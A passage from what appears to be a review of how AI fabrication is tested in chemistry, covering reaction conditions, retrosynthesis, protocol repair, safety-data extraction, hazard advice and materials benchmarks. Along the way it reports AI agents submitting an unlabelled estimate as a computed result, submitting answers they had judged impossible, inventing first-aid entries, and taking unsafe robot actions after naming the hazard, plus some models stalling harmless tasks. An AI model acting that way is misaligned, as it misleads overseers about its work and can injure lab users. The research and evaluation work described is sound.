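Recipes are harder to check than molecular structures because there is rarely only one right answer. Software can confirm that a molecule contains an ester, but not that a recipe will produce that molecule. Several acids, solvents and temperatures may turn the same starting materials into the same product, so a proposal that differs from the published recipe isn't necessarily wrong, and may be plausible but untried. A proposal that matches the literature may still be a lucky guess, since many reactions of the same type use similar conditions.

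Whether an answer contains a fabrication also depends on its wording. "Heat the mixture for two hours" is a proposal, to be judged only by whether it works. But attributing the two hours to a published procedure that doesn't exist is fabrication, even if two hours turns out to be enough.

### One ester, four checks

Students in teaching laboratories often make isoamyl acetate by heating isoamyl alcohol with acetic acid and a little sulfuric acid as a catalyst. Suppose a database records one set of conditions for this reaction: two molecules of acetic acid for each molecule of alcohol, sulfuric acid, no solvent, 115 °C and one hour. Four models each generate this procedure with one change. The last column gives the result that textbook chemistry predicts.

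| Change | Exact match | Match within 10 °C | Chemist's review | Running the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 °C instead of 115 °C | Fail | Pass | Pass | Ester forms |
| *p*-Toluenesulfonic acid instead of sulfuric acid | Fail | Fail | Pass | Ester forms |
| Equal amounts of acetic acid and alcohol | Pass, if the check ignores amounts | Pass, if the check ignores amounts | Pass, with a comment on the yield | Less ester forms |
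| Sodium hydroxide instead of sulfuric acid | Fail | Fail | Fail | No useful amount of ester |

*p*-Toluenesulfonic acid is a strong acid that catalyzes the reaction, as sulfuric acid does. Sodium hydroxide turns acetic acid into sodium acetate, which doesn't react with the alcohol. Both matching methods give these two proposals the same mark, although only the first works.

They can also miss a difference in yield, the share of the maximum possible product that a chemist obtains. Esterification is reversible and stops short of completion. If *a* is the number of acetic acid molecules per alcohol molecule and *x* is the fraction of alcohol converted, then at equilibrium:

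*x*² ÷ ((1 − *x*)(*a* − *x*)) ≈ 4

With equal amounts, *x* is about 67%. With twice as much acetic acid, it is about 85%.

A matching program takes a fraction of a second, a chemist takes minutes and a reaction can take most of a day. It makes sense to run the program first and send the mismatches to a chemist, who can choose which ones are worth testing in the lab. The chemist should also check a sample of the matches, or nobody will notice errors in the amounts.

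In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that call software tools and act on the results over several steps. On each of 150 tasks, an agent could propose up to ten sets of reagents, solvents and temperature. A set passed only if every substance matched the reference in its role and the temperature was within 10 °C of the reference. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 45.3% of the tasks. Under this rule, *p*-toluenesulfonic acid would fail in the ester example, so some of the conditions proposed for the other 54.7% may have been workable.

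The team also removed 52,940 reactions from the source database because their records gave conflicting conditions. Some of the conflicts were probably errors, since the database labels palladium, a metal catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions. But some of the removed reactions may work under more than one set of conditions, and a test could accept any of the recorded conditions for those.

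Allowing ten attempts also makes a lucky match more likely. A useful control is a program that always gives the most common conditions for the type of reaction. On Crucible's yield questions, the best model predicted 26% of yields to within ten percentage points, the same score as a similar control that gave the same number every time.

The models also overestimated yields. GLM-5.3 predicted a yield of 80% for a reaction that gave 0.5%, after rejecting the possibility that an additive would poison the catalyst. For reactions with yields below 20%, only one of 140 predictions was within ten percentage points of the actual yield. One likely reason is the shortage of published failures. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) notes this bias toward successful reactions in patents, a major source of reaction data.

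### Routes that look right on paper

*SureRoute*, a September 2026 study by Zhou, Chen and colleagues at the AI chemistry company XtalPi, relied on chemists' review. It tested retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a target molecule to starting materials, on 350 molecules from industrial projects. Each method proposed up to five ways to make the target in one reaction, and chemists inspected the one it ranked first.

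The study counts a route as a "chemical hallucination" if another functional group may compete with the intended one or if the reaction has no plausible mechanism. This definition is broader than fabrication, because a route can be bad even when all its starting materials are real.

| Method | Top route matched the reference | Chemical hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 27.4% |
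| GPT-5.5 | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 18.9% |
| Seven specialised single-step models | 30.3–33.1% | 14.3–19.7% |
| SureRoute | 74.3% | 4.6% |

One target molecule had a carboxylic acid next to an ether. All seven specialised models and two of the language models proposed making the ether last, from a phenol. But the carboxylic acid loses its hydrogen more readily than the phenol, so it would react first and form an ester instead. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided this problem by proposing to make the acid last from an aldehyde, through oxidation. That route was chemically sound, but it counted as a miss because it differed from the reference.

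The failure rates of the language models and the specialised models overlap, although the paper says that the language models did worse than every specialised model. Claude's failure rate corresponds to 66 of the 350 targets, while the weakest specialised model, LocalRetro, failed on 69. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek did clearly worse.

SureRoute's own rate should be read with more caution because XtalPi built the system, defined the measure and employed the inspectors. The paper doesn't say whether the inspectors knew which method had proposed each route. SureRoute also ranks a published route to the exact target first if its database contains one, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with judgment.

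The team also used SureRoute's checking program to reorder the ten best routes from each method. After that, the hallucination rates of the three language models fell to between 0% and 0.9%. But these rates cover only faults the program can detect, so they don't show how many others remained. The rates before reordering are identical to the chemists' figures for all 11 methods, so it is unclear how independent the chemists' inspections were.

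Nobody ran the 350 routes to see which would fail. The comparison with reference routes also ignored reagents and solvents, so the study mainly tests the choice of starting materials. A chemist might fix the faulty ether route by temporarily protecting the carboxylic acid.

### Altered, missing and shuffled steps

Testers can avoid the problem of several right answers by planting an error in a working procedure. Most tests of this kind cover biology. LAB-Bench, from 2024, used multiple-choice questions about faulty protocols (written laboratory procedures). Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), has 125 protocol questions with open answers. Experts changed a detail, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The model reads about the failed result and has to name the cause. The instructions limit the answer to one error, because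 models tend to suggest several changes. On the task types that both benchmarks cover, accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2, partly because models no longer had options to choose from.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *BioProBench*, built tests from about 27,000 protocols and ran them on ten models from early 2025 or before:

| Task | Best result |
|---|---|
| Put shuffled steps back in order | 51.8% exactly right (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
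| Decide whether a step is valid | 64.8% correct (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Write a full protocol | 42.8% of the reference steps present (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

The ordering score is harsh. Gemini put about 90% of step pairs in the right order, and swapping some steps makes no difference. For example, a student making isoamyl acetate can add the alcohol or the acetic acid first, but must wash the product before drying it. A fairer test would list the pairs whose order matters.

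The second result is weak because about half the steps contained errors, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4 Turbo was usually right when it reported an error, but it missed 84% of the errors. Models also gave correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. In a version that required an explanation, Gemini judged 68.5% of the steps correctly but scored only 39% on whether its explanations matched the true ones.

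For the writing task, software counted a reference step as present if the model had written a step with similar wording. A step with the wrong temperature could still count, so the score detects omissions better than invented values.

GPT-5 did about as well as the earlier models. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 got 67.7% of the validity questions and 48.9% of the orderings right.

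In October 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues, in *LabCompiler*, tested newer models on 2,000 protocols, each with one planted fault. The models had to identify the type of fault and repair it, and two model judges graded the repairs. Claude Opus 5 scored as follows:

| Fault | Type identified | Repair score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value or reagent | 79.4% | 61.2 |
| Missing critical step | 78.4% | 38.9 |
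| Steps that contradict each other | 54.4% | 56.2 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4% | 25.3 |

The model usually detected that a step was missing but often failed to restore it correctly. This matters because a protocol with a fabricated replacement step may look complete.

The scoring can reward guessing on the vague instructions. In one example, "add 500 µL of PBS" (a salt solution) became "add an appropriate amount of buffer". A repair must agree with the original to get full marks, but the rest of the protocol may give no way to work out the amount. A guess of 500 µL can then score higher than a question about how much to add. LabCompiler itself leaves such gaps for a person to fill, and a test of fabrication should give credit to models that do the same.

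Planted faults may also differ from the ones people make. To check this, the researchers collected 259 errors from protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the type of 43.6% of these errors and 50.8% of the planted ones. Its repair score was 39.5 on the student errors and 35.9 on the planted ones. At least for this model, the planted faults were a reasonable substitute for real ones.

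Like MolErr2Fix, the main test contains only faulty items, so it can't measure false alarms. BioLP-bench partly addresses this by including harmless changes that a model should ignore. Four open models scored only 12.5% to 25.0% on BioLP-bench, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Testers also need a rule for errors that spoil later steps. *BioPRM* (2026) marks the step that contains the error but doesn't automatically mark later steps, so one mistake isn't counted several times.

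Scientists often adapt protocols as well as repair them. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) based 149 questions on changes that scientists had made to published protocols. Claude Opus 5 received 59.2% of the rubric points, and eight other models received between 34.1% and 47.1%. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested, graded all the answers. Only one question was about chemical synthesis, so these results provide little evidence about chemistry. *K-Bench* (2026) names ChemReason-Bench as a comparable test for experimental chemistry.

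### Running the proposed conditions

Few teams have run enough model-proposed reactions to report a success rate. One exception is the MOSAIC team, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Their system consists of 2,498 specialist models made by further training Llama 3.1 8B, according to the project's code page, *MOSAIC*. Briefly's *Collective Intelligence for AI Assisted Chemical Synthesis*, a summary of the paper, reports an overall laboratory success rate of 71% and more than 35 new compounds. A news report quoted in Briefly's *This AI has chemical expertise* says that researchers made 35 compounds using the recommended conditions without further adjustment.

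This is much better evidence than a match with a database, because the reactions were new. If each compound was one success, the team made about 50 attempts, and chance could move the rate by about 13 percentage points either way. The rate also needs a comparison, because the model would have added little if a laboratory could succeed 65% of the time on the same targets by running the most common conditions for each type of reaction.

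Other trials measured something different:

- **Chemma**, a language model trained on reactions, worked with optimisation software and chemists on a coupling reaction that nobody had reported. Kumar and colleagues write that they found a suitable solvent and ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) within 15 runs and obtained a 67% yield. That is the amount of product from one reaction, so it isn't comparable with MOSAIC's 71%.
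- **Pagel and colleagues** (2026) used a language model to translate published syntheses into instructions for robots, which ran six of them. This tests whether a model can copy a procedure faithfully. The team selected the six, so they don't provide a general failure rate.
- **ChemCrow**, which connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools, planned and ran syntheses of the insect repellent DEET and three catalysts, although chemists and a model judge disagreed about the quality of its answers.

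Kumar and colleagues warn against crediting the language model with the whole result when other software chooses the experiments or controls the equipment. A team could find out what the model contributes by repeating the trial without it.

Recorded experiments are a cheaper substitute for new ones. In part of Crucible, agents chose conditions from published screens, in which chemists had measured the yields of many combinations, and received the real yield for each choice. With *y* as the best yield the agent found, *m* as the best available and *r* as the expected best from the same number of random choices, the score is:

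(*y* − *r*) ÷ (*m* − *r*)

A score of zero means the agent did no better than random choice. The best model, Ling-3.0-Flash, averaged 0.464, although it ranked twelfth on the whole benchmark. On one type of coupling reaction, the three top-ranked models started with the ligands XPhos or SPhos and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, which had the highest average yield in most of the tasks.

This method accepts any conditions that work and includes failures. It catches one kind of fabrication directly, because an agent that reports conditions it never tested scores zero. But it only covers reactions that someone has already screened, and models may have seen the results in training.

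### How tools change the failures

Tools reduce the need to answer from memory. The 14 models in Crucible scored between 12.9% and 24.2% without tools and between 30.2% and 54.5% with them. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that tools help more with some chemistry tasks than others and create new ways to fail.

Suppose an agent has to write a procedure for making isoamyl acetate. It might choose the wrong tool, such as a route planner that returns starting materials but no temperature, and fill in the temperature from memory. A reader could easily assume the number came from the software. The agent might instead misread a valid result, copying the ester's boiling point of 288 °F as 288 °C. It might also find correct instructions for washing and drying the product but put the drying first, which would leave the ester wet. Claim-level scoring would probably miss this last error, because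 each step is correct by itself.

Liu, Li and colleagues found similar failures in the agents' records. When Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a molecule from measurements, it ranked its preferred candidate first, ahead of one with the right formula, even though a tool had reported that the preferred candidate's formula was wrong. Seven other tasks were much like questions about invented diseases, because no molecule could satisfy the stated constraints and the correct response was to submit nothing. The agents had software to check their answers, but they submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a constraint could not be met.

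In a third case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro planned eight calculations of a molecule's energy, but the software rejected four because they exceeded the computing budget. The agent determined that the remaining results weren't enough, estimated the missing value and submitted 4.50 kilocalories per mole, twice the reference value. Without a label, such an estimate looks like the result of a completed calculation.

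Evaluators should therefore save every tool call and trace each number in the final answer back to its source. This would expose DeepSeek's estimate, but it wouldn't catch an error by Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which used an unsuitable method to calculate a reaction's energy barrier. All six of its calculations finished normally, and it reported the wrong answer they produced.

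## Testing safety data and hazard advice

A procedure that gives a good yield can still injure the person who runs it. A model can help with safety by copying hazard data from a document, such as the flash point on a supplier's safety data sheet, or by advising from its own knowledge, for example on what might go wrong when a class heats ethanol on a hot plate.

Copying safety data and giving hazard advice need separate tests. An evaluator can check a copied value against the safety data sheet, and anything the model adds is a fabrication in that setting, even if it is true. Hazard advice usually has no single source, so evaluators compare it with a list of hazards that experts wrote or approved beforehand.

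### Copying from safety data sheets

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction*, Grill, Bayer and Berlinger (2026) tested how well four models from 2024 and early 2025 extract information from safety data sheets. They used ten recent sheets from manufacturers such as BASF and Merck. For each sheet, the models filled in a template of 235 fields, including the product's name, exposure limits and first aid. The team then compared every field with a reference version that people had checked.

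The most accurate model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got 84% of the fields right when it received the sheet as text and reasoned step by step. No model reached 90%, the level that Grill and colleagues consider necessary for unsupervised use.

A sheet rarely has an entry for every field, and a model that fills an empty one is making something up. The false-positive rate measures how often this happens:

false-positive rate = empty fields the model filled in ÷ all empty fields

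The not-found rate is the share of fields with an entry that the model left blank. Across the 21 combinations of model, prompt and file format, the false-positive rate ranged from 11% to 28%. These four all used step-by-step reasoning:

| Model and input | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Not-found rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, text | 84% | 11% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, text | 79% | 19% | 14% |
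| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original PDF | 73% | 22% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, text | 66% | 28% | 25% |

With text input, Gemini and Claude missed the same share of entries, but Claude filled in empty fields almost twice as often. Gemini's false-positive rate doubled when it read the PDF directly.

Gemini's accuracy on text is 84%, but it should be between 86% and 89% if every error is either an invented entry or a missing one. Some entries may instead have contained wrong values. If the model writes that the eyes should be rinsed for fifteen minutes and the sheet gives ten, the entry is neither invented nor missing. The way the team averaged results over sections and documents could also explain the gap. Evaluators should report wrong values as a third category, because a reader may act on them as readily as on an invented entry.

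### How high accuracy hides invented first aid

Suppose the sheet for an acidic descaler has entries in 225 of the 235 fields and leaves ten empty, including the one for first aid after swallowing. A model produces this result:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 225 fields with an entry | 220 copied correctly | 5 left blank |
| 10 empty fields | 4 left empty | 6 filled in |

The model's accuracy is 95% (224 out of 235), above the 90% threshold, but its false-positive rate is 60%. One of the six invented entries might be "induce vomiting" in the field for swallowing. That advice is dangerous for an acid, which would burn the throat again on the way up, and someone reading the database would think it came from the manufacturer.

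Even if the model had filled in all ten empty fields, its accuracy would still be 94%. When few fields are empty, readers can learn almost nothing from accuracy about how often a model invents entries. Grill and colleagues don't report how many of their fields were empty, so readers can't convert the 11% into a number of invented entries per sheet. If a sheet had 40 empty fields, 11% would be about four invented entries and 19% about eight.

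Some of the false positives may be harmless. In the paper's sample output, the field for protecting first-aiders is empty, while the one for treatment contains "none". If the reference had an empty field and the model wrote "none", a simple comparison might count this as a fabrication. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding beforehand which expressions mean a field is empty.

The sample output's caption identifies the product as sulfuric acid, but the listed symptoms include drowsiness and narcosis and don't include burns. These symptoms fit an organic solvent better, so the team may have printed the entry for another product. A chemist would probably notice, but a program that compares a model's output with a reference can't detect a mistake in the reference.

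### Ten documents and 50,000 fields

Grill and colleagues say their evaluation covers more than 50,000 extracted fields. That total probably counts each field 21 times, because they tested 21 configurations on the same ten sheets of 235 fields each, which makes 49,350. The ten sheets contain at most 2,350 different fields.

This matters because errors within a document are related. If a model misreads the layout of one manufacturer's exposure table, it may get every value in that table wrong. Gemini's best configuration scored 84% and GPT-4o's scored 81%, a gap that could easily disappear with ten different sheets. The sample also consists of recent sheets with digital text, and a scan of an old sheet from a small supplier would probably be harder to read.

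Another weakness of the ranking, which combines accuracy (70%), speed (20%) and cost (10%), is that an invented first-aid instruction lowers a model's score no more than a missing revision date. Grill and colleagues do recommend that a person check the fields where errors matter most, such as hazards, first aid and protective equipment. There seem to be no published results for newer models on these sheets.

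### Emergency advice from memory

Some hazard advice has an official answer. American firefighters who arrive at a chemical spill consult the *Emergency Response Guidebook*. In *ChEmREF*, Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025) asked six models for advice on 100 chemicals listed in the guidebook, without showing them its text. A model judge then compared the answers with the official advice. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 52.7%, with partly correct answers earning half a point.

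The models often left out numbers. Where the manual gave a distance, a time or another quantity, they gave a value of the right kind in only 20% of cases. For those values, the team calculated the average relative error:

relative error = |model's value − manual's value| ÷ manual's value

The average relative error was 2.0 for GPT-4o and 120 for ChemLLM, a small chemistry model. Surana and colleagues treat this error as a measure of caution, because the models tended to overestimate. ChemLLM's average must come from very large overestimates, since an underestimate cannot have a relative error above 1.

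Relative error is a misleading measure for safety distances because it can't exceed 1 when an answer is too low. Suppose a manual recommends keeping people 330 feet away. A model that answers 990 feet has a relative error of 2.0, while one that answers 33 feet has an error of 0.9. The second answer scores better but could put people inside the danger zone. A test of safety distances should report values that are too low separately from those that are too high.

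### Recognising hazards in a laboratory

Most laboratory hazards depend on what people are doing, so no manual lists them all. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026) is the best-known test of language models' knowledge of laboratory safety. It has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 laboratory scenarios. In 3,128 open tasks based on the scenarios, a model has to identify hazards or predict the consequences of unsafe actions. The team tested 19 models.

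People may well act on hazard advice from language models. In a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10% regularly used language models to design experiments, and more than 30% rated their trust in the suggestions at three out of five or higher.

GPT-4o did best on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 86.55% correct. It had drafted the questions and many of the wrong options, which may have raised its score, although at least two experts checked each question against its source. On the open tasks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85% for predicting consequences, but no model reached 70% for identifying hazards.

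One of GPT-4o's wrong answers contained an invented hazard. The question was which pair of substances is most likely to be synergistic, meaning more toxic together than their separate effects would suggest. The right answer was alcohol and chlorinated solvents. GPT-4o chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride because both can harm the liver, but according to the experts' explanation, their effects add up without reinforcing each other.

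Both chemicals are real and toxic, so a search for invented names would find nothing wrong. GPT-4o had written that alcohol and chlorinated solvents together may increase liver damage, but it still picked the other pair, which counts as one wrong letter in the score.

### Stated confidence

A false warning like this does more harm if the model presents it as certain. ChemBench, a general chemistry benchmark published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025, includes safety questions and asks models how confident they are in their answers. In summarising ChemBench and a similar benchmark, Surana and colleagues list hallucinations and overconfident predictions among the weaknesses such tests have found.

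To see why stated confidence is worth testing, suppose two models each answer 100 questions about hazard labels and get 70 right. Each describes itself as confident in 80 answers and unsure about 20:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right when confident | 56 of 80 (70%) | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| Right when unsure | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Errors found by checking only the unsure answers | 6 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

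Model A's confidence does not indicate whether its answers are correct, so a chemist who checked only its 20 unsure answers would find no more errors than by checking 20 at random. Checking the same number of Model B's unsure answers would catch more than half of its errors, but would miss the 14 wrong answers it gave confidently.

### Why long lists score well

For each scenario in the open tasks, Zhou and colleagues have a list of points that a good answer should contain. They use a model to judge which points an answer mentions, and the score is the share mentioned. They reviewed more than 200 of these judgments and found no mistakes.

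In one scenario, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. The reference list has three risks: the vapour could catch fire, hot containers or spilled solvent could burn someone, and people could breathe in too much vapour. GPT-4o listed flammable vapours, open containers and faulty temperature control, but it described a fire in each case, so it covered only one of the three risks.

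Coverage is a good way to find omissions, but it doesn't penalise invented hazards. Suppose two models answer the question about the solvents as follows:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed | 2 | 12 |
| On the experts' list | 2 | 3 |
| Real but not on the list | 0 | 5 |
| Invented | 0 | 4 |
| Coverage | 67% | 100% |
| Share of listed hazards that are real | 100% | 67% |

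One of the four invented claims might be that warm ethanol and toluene react to produce a poisonous gas, and the long answer would still get a perfect score. A student who read it might buy a gas detector she doesn't need, or stop trusting the list and ignore the warning about burns.

Answer length probably affected the hazard identification ranking. GPT-4o-mini came first with 67.85%, ahead of the larger GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues noticed that it wrote longer answers, which gave it more chances to match the reference list. When they required every model to list exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini both beat it. Length didn't explain everything, since a smaller model from the French company Mistral still beat a larger one.

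Requiring every model to list the same number of hazards makes the ranking fairer but also encourages fabrication. A model that must list ten hazards in a room with six has to split them up, repeat itself or make some up. Scores rose less when the required number went from five to ten than when it went from three to five, so at least some of the extra items added nothing to the score. A test of fabrication should set a maximum and let the model list fewer.

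The same problem can affect training. Zhou and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on half of the scenarios, and it then nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 at identifying hazards. The training answers were written to cover every reference point, so we can't tell from a coverage score whether the model learned more about safety or learned to write more comprehensive lists.

*RECALL-MM* (2025), a study of recalled consumer products, used an even more generous measure. The model could pick several of ten hazard categories, and its answer counted as correct if it included the one in the recall record. A model that picked all ten every time would score 100%. The prompt also instructed the model not to leave any hazard field empty, whereas someone copying a safety data sheet would want missing entries left blank.

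### Penalising hazards that experts did not list

Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *LABSHIELD*, used a measure that does penalise extra hazards. They photographed 164 tasks with a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a second test, with semi-open answers, the models had to identify the hazards, rate the danger and write a plan for the robot. Experts had marked the hazards in each scene from fixed lists. This let the team calculate recall (the share of the experts' hazards that a model found) and precision (the share of the model's hazards that the experts had marked).

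For one group of hazards, GPT-5.2 had a recall of 60.8% and a precision of 26.4%. On average, about three-quarters of the hazards it named were not on the experts' list. Some may have been real risks that the experts hadn't marked, but people with laboratory training who took the same test had a precision of 87.8%, so the list can't have been severely incomplete. To find out how many of the extra hazards were invented, experts would have to check each one against the photographs.

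The main result of the study is that models scored 32 points lower on the semi-open test than on the multiple-choice questions. The two scores measure different things, because the first is an average of precision, recall, plan quality and several other measures, while the second is simply the share of correct answers. Some drop would be likely even for a perfectly consistent model. The human participants provide a useful comparison:

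| | Multiple choice | Semi-open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 92.0 | 87.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 22.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 31.5 |
| Average of 26 models | – | – | 32.0 |

The scoring alone therefore can't explain most of the drop. Two of the 26 models scored almost zero on planning, perhaps because they didn't follow the required format, but the average would still be about 30 points without them. A laboratory choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet by their multiple-choice scores would have found them identical, although they differed by almost ten points on the semi-open test.

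A low score here can also mean that a model didn't see something. Sun and colleagues found that models tended to overlook transparent glassware. This makes the benchmark realistic for robots, but less useful for measuring what models know about hazards. (Hazards that models invented from photographs of a polymer laboratory come up in the discussion of materials.)

### Why retrieval often lowered scores

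One way to make up for a model's missing knowledge is to give it safety documents. Zhou and colleagues built a searchable collection from their sources, which included guidance from the US workplace safety regulator and the World Health Organization. For each question, software found the two most relevant passages, cut them to 500 tokens each (a few hundred words) and added them before the question.

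Most models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did worse with the passages than without them. A few open models improved on particular tasks, but none improved on all of them. The decline is surprising because the multiple-choice questions came from key points that experts had taken from the same documents, so the collection should usually have contained the answer.

The team attributes this to "contextual distraction", in which general safety advice draws the model's attention away from the details of the question. In the solvent scenario, for example, a passage about fire safety might lead a model to list even more ways to start a fire and leave out burns. Alternatively, the search may often have found the wrong passages. Zhou and colleagues suspected this when they tested ChemCrow, the agent with chemistry tools, which also did slightly worse on the multiple-choice questions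 than the same model without tools.

If poor search is the problem, improving it would help, but it might not if correct passages distract the model. To tell these two explanations apart, an evaluator could have an expert choose the right passage for each question, then compare the model's scores with that passage, with no passage and with an irrelevant one.

*Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the study, suggests having the model answer first, then retrieve documents and reconcile its answer with them. This seems sensible for advice, because the documents would be used to check the answer instead of influencing it from the start. No published results show that anyone has tested this method on this benchmark.

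These results are not a reason to have models quote safety data from memory. A flash point or exposure limit for a particular product should come from its safety data sheet, and the earlier results on short factual questions show how much search can help with lookups. The tests here paired retrieval with general guidance and questions that required judgment, which is a much harder use.

### Results from newer models

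The models tested on LabSafety Bench were already old when the study came out, as the commentary points out, and there seem to be no published results on the benchmark from late-2026 models. Two related tests give some idea of how newer models do.

For *LabOPBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had experienced researchers write 756 open questions based on real laboratory records, each with its own rubric. GPT-5.5 scored highest on the experimental safety questions, at 46.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36.9%. Only 21 questions covered safety, so one question could change a score by almost five points. GPT-5.5 was also one of the two judges. The low scores partly reflect how hard the benchmark is. On a set of 100 synthesis questions, participants with PhD-level training averaged 45.9%, about two points more than Claude.

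*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested whether models act on the hazards they recognise. In each of its 11 tasks, following a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm because of something in the scene. Four of the tasks came from LabSafety Bench scenarios. In one, the model is told to put away everything that needs to stay cold, but one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for reagents. The models answered as chatbots in some versions of the tasks and controlled a simulated robot arm in others.

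Overall, the models took the unsafe action in 14% of runs in the basic chat version and 47% with the robot arm. The whole increase came from three open models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10% in every version, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31%. In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. A high score for identifying hazards is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid them.

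Alt also included harmless versions of the tasks, which most hazard benchmarks lack. GPT-6.1 Sol failed to finish 32% of the harmless laboratory tasks and GPT-6 Astra 41%, often because they stopped to ask how to dispose of a harmless liquid. Without the harmless versions, both models would have looked almost perfect. However, asking is different from inventing a hazard, and a cautious supervisor might welcome the question.

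The chat versions had another weakness. When a model had to move a knife and the only free surface was a child's toy box, some answers put the knife in a knife block that wasn't in the scene. Such an answer can look safe to a judge who reads only the text, but a robot would have nowhere to put the knife.

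## Testing claims about materials

A chemist can identify most small molecules from their structure, but a solid needs a longer description. Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, can form anatase or rutile crystals, which have the same formula but differ in density, hardness and response to light. Strong heating turns anatase into rutile.

A model can fabricate claims about a material by inventing a hardness that nobody has measured, reporting a crystal phase that the source never mentions, or attributing a firing recipe to a paper that contains none. It can also present a known material as new. One database record is enough to refute that claim, but the person searching has to know which name to look for. For example, *LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026) cites a battery paper that shortens the formula of a five-element compound to "Na0.8".

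### Why a formula is not enough

Chong and Colindres, of the company Radical AI, built their test from 19 papers on alloys. The papers describe 101 materials but only 68 compositions, because the same mixture of metals can become several materials with different properties. In one paper, researchers made two samples of an alloy of iron, cobalt, chromium, nickel and molybdenum under different pressures. If a model gave one sample's hardness for the other, the claim would be wrong even though the number was real and the paper and composition were correct.

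Two of the papers give a "fracture strain", but the numbers aren't comparable because one team compressed its alloy until it broke and the other pulled its alloy apart.

Another problem is that many databases contain computed values as well as measured ones. Standard calculations put silicon's band gap, which determines how it conducts electricity, at about 0.6 electronvolts, while the measured value is about 1.1. A grader with the computed figure in the answer key would mark the measured one wrong. Even databases of measurements contain errors. When Chong and Colindres compared their own data with a hand-built alloy database covering 18 of the same papers, only 87.4% of the measured values matched. They didn't check whether matching numbers belonged to the same property, so the real agreement may be lower.

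There is less evidence on fabrication in materials science than in medicine, where Omar and colleagues alone collected 5,400 responses to patient cases containing invented findings. Nobody seems to have published a similar test for materials, or reported how often a current model invents a property value when it answers from memory.

### HalluMat and the trouble with similar sentences

*HalluMat* (Vangala, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that comes closest in its aims. The team collected 2,629 questions about materials, reworded some of them to make 640 more, and had LLaMA-2 models from 2023 answer them all. They took the reference answers from published papers and databases, including the Materials Project, whose values are largely computed. Software scored each answer's similarity to the reference using BERT, an older language model that turns text into lists of numbers that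 can be compared.

The team labelled 2,346 answers as high hallucination, 872 as medium and only 57 as low. (These add up to 3,275, six more than the number of answers.) Taken at face value, 72% of the answers were badly wrong. But similarity is a poor measure of truth, as these sentences about alumina, a common ceramic, show:

| Sentence | True? | Words shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Alumina melts at about 2,072 °C and is an electrical insulator. | Yes | – |
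| Alumina melts at about 1,072 °C and is an electrical insulator. | No | 10 of 11 |
| Al₂O₃ stays solid until roughly 2,070 °C and barely conducts current. | Yes | 2 of 11 |

BERT compares meaning as well as wording, so it would score the third sentence higher than a word count does. It would still probably rate the second as nearly identical to the reference, although an engineer who believed that sentence would reject a suitable alumina crucible for melting copper. Style can also lower the score. If LLaMA-2 wrote three paragraphs where the reference had one sentence, the answer could look like a hallucination even if every word was true.

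Vangala and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on similarity and that materials science needs something more specific. They also built a detector that asks the model the same question several times, looks for contradictions and, if necessary, searches Google Scholar and Wikipedia. Part of the detector has the same weakness, because it links statements that resemble each other and treats isolated ones as contradictory. It would closely link the two melting points above even though they contradict each other, and it might isolate a true remark about alumina's colour and so treat it as contradictory.

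The detector's reported accuracy is 82.2%, and its recall is 62%. Measured against the published labels, a program that labelled every answer "high" would be right 72% of the time. The detector is also credited with reducing hallucination rates by 30%, but the team's evaluation compares the labels before and after the detector ran. Some of the improvement may therefore come from relabelling answers rather than making them better. A more convincing test would have materials scientists check a few hundred answers claim by claim.

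### PolyReal and the invented heating mantle

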